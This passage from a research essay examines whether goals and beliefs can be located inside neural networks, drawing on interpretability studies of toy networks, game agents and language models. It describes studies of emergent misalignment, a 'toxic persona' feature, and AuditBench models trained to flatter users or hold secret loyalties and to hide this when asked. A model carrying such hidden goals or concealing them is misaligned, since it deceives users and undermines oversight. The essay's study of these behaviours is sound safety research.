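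An algorithm that remembers the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation. The network seemed to keep the information, because a search trained on only 1,000 examples could fit over 99% of them. With 1,280,000 examples, the search never got above 55%, probably because the translation it needed was too complicated. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard such translations were to learn, but they were hard to learn for only this one of the three algorithms tested.

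The researchers then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm that compares both pairs still reached over 80% on the same-different task.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was the one about John, Mary and the drink, and the algorithm's only intermediate variable was whether the giver was named first or second. The Pythia models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task, yet models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random. The largest model didn't begin to learn the task until about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation gave a near-perfect match at every step.

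These matches probably occur because a random network scrambles its input without losing it, and a powerful enough search can learn to unscramble the input and do the task itself. The theorem doesn't explain them, because untrained networks get the answers wrong and so break its fifth assumption. These networks had no knowledge of who gets the drink, so the search can't have found where that knowledge is located.

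When Sutter and colleagues tested a translation on names they hadn't used to fit it, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than about givers and receivers.

### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

Rival accounts can arise without exotic translations, or any translation at all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found thousands of them in a network trained to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively.

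They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still get every answer right when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such readings, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that behaved exactly like its intermediate steps under interventions. They tested two of 56 possible algorithms: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 perfect assignments of steps to neurons, including some for each algorithm. The same test therefore supported two algorithms and several locations for each.

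Larger networks had more accounts. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. A bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks.

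These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The circuit test shows only whether a part would be enough by itself, and two parts can both be enough if one backs up the other or contains it. Two locations for the same step can also both be correct if the network carries a value through one layer and then the next. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps also both passed a test that used interventions, and that result is harder to explain away.

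### Features that change on retraining

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different sets of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred across runs. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature within about 46 degrees of it.

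On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many recurred nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Deleting the stable features from the autoencoder's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial details such as fragments of words.

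The unstable features weren't just noise, because together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Four dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. One run might find the directions

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another might find

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

Both runs found the same subspace, and each set of directions spans all of it. But every direction in one set is at 60 or 120 degrees to every direction in the other, so no feature would count as recurring.

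The subspace may therefore be a more reliable location than any one feature. But the subspace Gerasimov and colleagues found is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so knowing that a feature is somewhere in it does little to locate the feature.

### Linear and simple translations

The usual way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which excludes the code used in the proof. This restriction also fits the results for the largest Pythia model, in which rotations came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence somewhat persuasive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear translations. Rotations sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

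Linearity is also an assumption about how networks encode things, and some networks violate it. A researcher who allowed only rotations would wrongly conclude that the recurrent networks that repeated sequences had no variable for the second symbol. Assuming linearity also doesn't guarantee a single account. The "exclusive or" network had 159 assignments even though they all used plain groups of neurons, which is a stricter requirement than allowing rotations.

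A more flexible rule is to prefer simple translations and accept complicated ones only when they fit much better. But someone still has to decide how much better the fit must be to justify the added complexity. Researchers who used probes argued about this for years without settling it, because a complex enough probe can learn a property for itself. Simplicity also didn't single out one account of the "exclusive or" network, and it would be odd to reject a completely different algorithm just because it needs one more neuron.

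Comparing the network with an untrained copy seems more useful than either rule. If a translation works equally well on the copy, its success is not evidence about what the network has learned. The eight-layer translation of the largest Pythia model fails this test. Sparse autoencoders need the same check, since Heap and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights also produce features with plausible descriptions.

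### Prediction and purpose

Geiger and colleagues test whether a translation helps predict what a network will do on new inputs and after further training. This test is the best of the restrictions, because it excludes a translation for failing at something researchers care about. It correctly rejects the translation that failed on new names. But the new inputs must differ in kind from the old ones. The score of over 80% in random same-different networks was also for inputs that the search hadn't seen, but those inputs were random vectors like the ones in training.

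Geiger and colleagues offer an argument about further training, but no experiment. Researchers could run one by fitting two rival translations, training the network a little more on other text, and testing both translations without refitting them. A translation that works like a look-up table would probably do badly, because its entries depend on exactly how the old weights respond to unusual activations.

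Another response is to accept that where a belief is located depends on one's purpose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers this view, and compares rival accounts of a network to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. If someone only wants to control a model's answers on a fixed set of prompts, several accounts may work equally well. But someone who wants to remove a fact permanently needs to find the weights that store it, as the experiments with planted facts showed.

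Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that researchers should say which class of explanations they have established, because evidence usually supports a whole class that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in a researcher's prompts, no analysis of those prompts can show which of the two a direction represents.

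On this approach, a researcher can assert whatever all the surviving accounts have in common. If 159 assignments all put a certain step in the first hidden layer but disagreed about which neurons carried it out, the researcher could name the layer but not the neurons. Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to circuits, arguing that a change in the model's behaviour after ablating a circuit doesn't show that the behaviour is located only there.

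### When rival accounts disagree

Whether a disagreement between two accounts matters depends on whether they ever predict different things. Here is another small network for "exclusive or", with inputs a and b:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

An output above 0 means "yes". Suppose two researchers agree that h₁ carries "at least one input is true" and that h₂ carries "both are true". One thinks the network answers "yes" when the first statement is true and the second is false, while the other thinks it answers "yes" whenever the two statements differ in truth value.

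| Case | At least one | Both | First account | Second account | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input true | No | No | No | No | No |
| One input true | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both inputs true | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| h₁ from the first case, h₂ from the third | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The accounts make the same prediction for every possible input, because both inputs can be true only if at least one is. They make different predictions for the patch in the last row, where the first account is correct. If the researchers only wanted to predict the intact network's behavior, they would have no reason to choose between the accounts.

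The researchers who placed the Space Needle's city in layers 9 and 17 could look for a similar case. They would keep their translations unchanged, write down what each predicts, and then test those predictions on questions in other languages, on unfamiliar kinds of question, such as ones about taxi fares, and on a version of the model with further training. If the layer 9 account kept failing while the layer 17 account succeeded, the layer 9 account would be wrong as an account of the belief, however well it fitted the original prompts. If each succeeded where the other failed, the model might carry the fact in different places for different kinds of question.

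If the two accounts agreed about the result of every possible manipulation, the model might carry the fact through both layers. But if they still described incompatible algorithms, there might be nothing more to find out about which was correct. Dennett accepts this about rival attributions of belief, and an interventionist should probably accept it here too, since no manipulation could favour either account.

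Researchers could also test the restrictions on networks where they already know the answer, such as Cloud and colleagues' model with one dimension reserved for "California". Someone who didn't know which dimension it was could collect rival accounts of where the model carries that content, and see whether choosing the linear account, the simplest one or the best predictor most often identified the right dimension.

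## Whether goals can be located as beliefs can

Researchers can learn where a model believes the Space Needle is by asking it. Identifying a goal takes longer, because it shows only in the model's behavior across many situations. To locate a goal, researchers also have to rule out beliefs and plans that could produce the same actions.

### Telling a goal from a belief

Suppose an AI travel assistant sends nearly every visitor to the Space Needle. Its final goal, meaning what it pursues for its own sake, might be to sell Space Needle tickets. It might instead want to please visitors and believe that they enjoy the Space Needle most. Its recommendations would be the same either way.

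Now suppose the assistant does want to please visitors, and a researcher changes some activations so that it recommends the aquarium instead. The change might have given it a new belief or a new goal:

| State of the assistant | Recommends | Believes visitors most enjoy | Recommends after learning that they now prefer the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Space Needle | Space Needle | Museum |
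| New belief about what visitors enjoy | Aquarium | Aquarium | Museum |
| New goal of selling aquarium tickets | Aquarium | Space Needle | Aquarium |

An intervention on a goal should change a model's actions in many settings but leave most of its answers about the world the same. The few that change should include its predictions of what it will recommend. A model's answers can also differ from its beliefs. For example, a model with the goal of selling aquarium tickets has a reason to lie about what visitors enjoy. Researchers would have to check its beliefs with a probe, or ask in a setting where the answer couldn't affect ticket sales.

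A final goal can also be hard to distinguish from a means to it. An assistant that wants to get visitors to the Space Needle may try to get them onto the monorail. If the monorail closes, this assistant will suggest a bus, whereas one that cares about the monorail for its own sake will not. An edit that removed only the first assistant's aim of filling the monorail might not last, because the model could work out again that the monorail was useful.

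### Objectives inside a search

A goal would be easiest to locate in a network that compared possible plans against a stored objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

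Training is a search for good weights, and it might produce a network that also performs search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search a mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, trivially that of behaving like a bottle cap, but a mesa-objective has to be represented inside the system.

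The mesa-objective may differ from what training rewarded. In an example from "Risks from Learned Optimization", training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well in training. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding the objective in such a network and replacing it. Researchers would identify the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, identify its search process, and aim the search at that concept. The proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and that its search can take a new target. Wentworth accepts that it also leaves open which target to choose.

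One critic in the comments doubted that a highly efficient search could take a new target. The chess program Stockfish is strong partly because it has shortcuts for judging whether a move will help it win. Those shortcuts and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth had answered a similar objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. A program looking for a route through a maze can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls, and this works for any destination.

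Wentworth also expects a general search process to call itself to solve smaller problems, so at any moment it may have several targets, most of which are only means. He proposes replacing the target of the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others. This neatly distinguishes a final goal from a means in computational terms. But researchers would have to find the outermost call, and a system that chooses its targets as it goes may not keep that call in a fixed place.

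### Whether goals only summarize behaviour

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think it is a mistake to expect an inner goal of this kind. They are replying to an argument that training will probably produce AIs that secretly plot against people, because more possible goals would lead to plotting than to honest cooperation. They think this argument is most plausible if one accepts "goal realism", the view that an AI's goals are more fundamental than its behaviour and explain it. A goal realist might picture a "goal slot" whose contents someone could replace while the rest of the AI carried on as before. (The phrase is Joe Carlsmith's.)

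Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism instead. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and people say it has a goal when that compactly describes its behavior. Dennett's chess program, which "wanted" to get its queen out early, would be a typical case.

One argument against expecting networks to have goal slots is that they are inefficient. A network that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and it couldn't take all the shortcuts that its present goal allows. Training for a particular task should therefore favour specialized networks.

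They also argue that an explicit objective may tell us little about what a system will do. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model writes N possible plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The result depends on the language model as well as the classifier. Suppose one plan in a thousand involves endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, and the classifier rates such plans safest. The chance that at least one of them is on the list is

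1 − 0.999ᴺ

This is about 1% if N is 10 and over 99.99% if N is 10,000. Increasing N would therefore turn a system that nearly always plans operations into one that nearly always avoids them, without changing its objective. Belrose and Pope add that even a very large N wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because there is no reason to expect the classifier to rate such a plan especially safe.

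This is a good argument against predicting a system's behaviour from its objective alone, but it doesn't show that the objective has no location. If an engineer replaced the classifier with one that estimated cost, the system would choose cheaper plans for many kinds of operations, and the language model's answers about medicine would stay the same. The classifier therefore passes the test for a located goal, although it can only choose among plans that the language model wrote.

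In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that goals supervene on behaviour, since an agent's goal can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. They take this to suggest that behaviour is more basic than goals. But a glass's fragility also supervenes on its behaviour and still has a basis in its molecules, and a goal could have an internal basis too. Belrose later described the section on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", so their case against the original argument doesn't depend on that section.

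Human beings are the best evidence that a general ability to pursue new goals can exist. In the discussion of the proposal to replace an AI's objective, Wentworth lists tasks that a colleague had to do over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Rules of thumb for each task probably don't explain how the colleague did them. But the tasks were probably all means to doing the job well, so they show that people can easily take on new intermediate goals. They are weaker evidence that people's final goals are separate and replaceable. Wentworth also thinks that most people act mainly on stored habits.

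Goal realism could therefore be true of some networks and false of others. Researchers have looked for goals inside small game-playing agents, where they can easily see what the agent is doing.

### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

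The network had to choose between the two in about 5,000 mazes. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had several goals and that its circumstances determined which one it pursued. A reductionist could describe the same facts as two habits.

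They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each of which is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 channels, the high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers patched in the channels' activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. When they patched 11 other channels chosen at random, it made little difference whether the cheese had been in the same place.

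The researchers could also redirect the network by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The network then often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation's position. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

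Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but they seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is, since a network that wanted to avoid cheese would need the same information. A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers measured how the layer's activations differ with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it usually made the network behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese. The second result would be surprising if the vector measured how much the network wanted the cheese.

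They also found a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version of it in which a path leads further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, and the researchers suggest that it raises the priority of going there. But the two mazes differ in whether the corner is reachable, so the vector may instead carry information about the maze. Subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go to the corner.

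If the network has the goal of reaching cheese, the basis of that goal is whatever makes it approach the place these channels mark, rather than avoid or ignore it. This mechanism is probably in later weights, which the experiments did not examine.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of its rules. For each square, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

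They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added a probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% of the time for a box's route. Random vectors of a similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

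What the researchers located is best described as a plan. It was not the agent's final goal, because the agent changed its route after the edit and still put every box on a target. The edit probably didn't work by making the agent believe the short route was blocked, because the researchers had trained the probes to predict the agent's movements, not the position of walls, and in the examples they show, the planned route decoded by the probes also changed.

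Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a similar agent's plan in individual channels, which they could read without a probe. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which show where a box or the agent will go next or later. When they erased the information these channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing this information from the other 37 channels lowered the rate by 10.5%, and erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

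The agent builds a plan by starting short paths at the boxes and at the targets and extending them until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. A separate group of channels mostly marks where the targets are, so the agent represents its plan separately from the positions of its targets.

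Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer and regard the activations in the path channels as a learned measure of how good each move is. The agent does seem to search. It is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, because the path channels rate particular moves and don't represent boxes on targets as good. The closest thing to a basis for that goal is the weights that start paths at target squares. Researchers could test whether the goal is located there by changing those weights so that paths started at some other kind of square. If the agent then pushed boxes to those squares in many different levels, while other channels still marked the targets correctly, the researchers would have a strong case that they had located a goal.

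The agent also prefers short routes, but no channel represents this preference. Training penalized every step, so the agent learned to favour short routes, but activations in the path channels don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The agent chooses the shorter route because it extends all paths at about the same speed, and the shorter one connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

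### A feature for a toxic persona

Language models have less definite goals than reaching cheese, so researchers have mostly looked for broad tendencies in them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder that split the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They compared the features' activity before and after training on bad advice, steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona"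 feature, responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters.

Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced such answers. The change in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison. This result is more informative than the optimized edits to random attention heads because the autoencoder learned its features from text like that used to train GPT-4o, so this feature was not built to produce bad behaviour.

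However, the researchers chose the features by their effects and used the steering strength that had the most effect while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies a similar rule to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. This approach measures how much control a feature can give, not what the feature does when the model runs without steering.

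One of Wang and colleagues' results comes close to the test for a goal. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but not give more factually incorrect answers, so its advice changed without an apparent change in its beliefs. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. This doesn't show that the sarcasm feature changed the model's beliefs, because sarcastic speakers often say things they know are false.

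The toxic persona feature still looks more like a character trait than a goal. Under its influence, the model talked like a comically evil character and recommended various bad things, with no sign that they served a common goal. A cruel person may have any number of goals, and the same cruelty might lead them to rob a bank one day and insult a friend the next. To show that the feature carried a goal, researchers would have to find an outcome that the model kept pursuing by different means.

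### Goals and beliefs about who is speaking

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations came from the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a persona subspace.

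The subspaces for four fields, including code and sports, overlapped over 600 times as much as random ones would. Nadaf then tested what the shared structure does:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout harmful training | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to a model with no harmful training | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector |
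| Stop harmful training from changing weights along it | 26.6% | 26.7% with no restriction |

The first two results are strong evidence that a change at this place can prevent or cause broad misbehaviour in this model, but they don't show that the weights store the tendency there. Restricting the weight updates had no effect, though that experiment trained a different set of weights from the first, so the comparison is rough. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of trained weights also failed. One of these edits left the dose that triggered misbehaviour unchanged. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model cut its misbehaviour by only 36%, while removing a random subspace didn't reduce it.

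Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf accepts that the intervention might remove the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all, which would be much more than deleting a goal.

Nadaf found the subspace by contrasting text attributed to a reckless speaker with the same text attributed to a cautious one, so the subspace may instead carry a belief about who is speaking. A model that predicts what a speaker will say next would give reckless advice if it represented that speaker as reckless, just as the maze network went wherever it represented the cheese to be. The model would still be disposed to continue in character, and only its belief about the speaker would have changed.

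When the speaker is the assistant, there may be no difference for a language model between representing the assistant as reckless and being reckless. But the same subspace might also affect how the model predicts other people's words. Researchers could test this by having the model continue a dialogue between two characters while changing the subspace only at one character's words. If only that character became reckless, and the model's own advice afterwards stayed cautious, the subspace would represent speakers in general. If every change also altered the model's own choices, it would be more reasonable to say that the subspace represents a trait of the model.

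### Finding a hidden tendency without locating it

Researchers can discover what a model is disposed to do without knowing where in the network that disposition is based. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours when asked, then gave an AI investigator different tools for identifying each model's behaviour.

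The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts, as one would expect if a goal shows only across many situations. An audit can therefore succeed without providing any evidence about where the goal is located. Models were also easier to audit when researchers had implanted the behaviour by training them on documents rather than on examples of it.

Models that researchers have trained to have a particular tendency would be good subjects for an experiment on locating goals, because the researchers know which tendency they put in. Suppose a model secretly favours one country, and a researcher finds a direction that seems to control this. Reversing the direction should change the model's trade advice, its news summaries and its choice of suppliers, but not its answers about the country's economy and history. A model that came to believe the country was dangerous would also give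 less favourable advice, without any change in loyalty.

The researcher could then block one way of helping the country, for instance by telling the model that it may not recommend suppliers. A model with the goal of helping the country would have a reason to look for another way, unlike a model that had only learned to praise the country in certain situations. If reversing the direction also stopped the model from looking for other ways to help, the evidence would favour the view that the researcher had located a goal rather than a habit.
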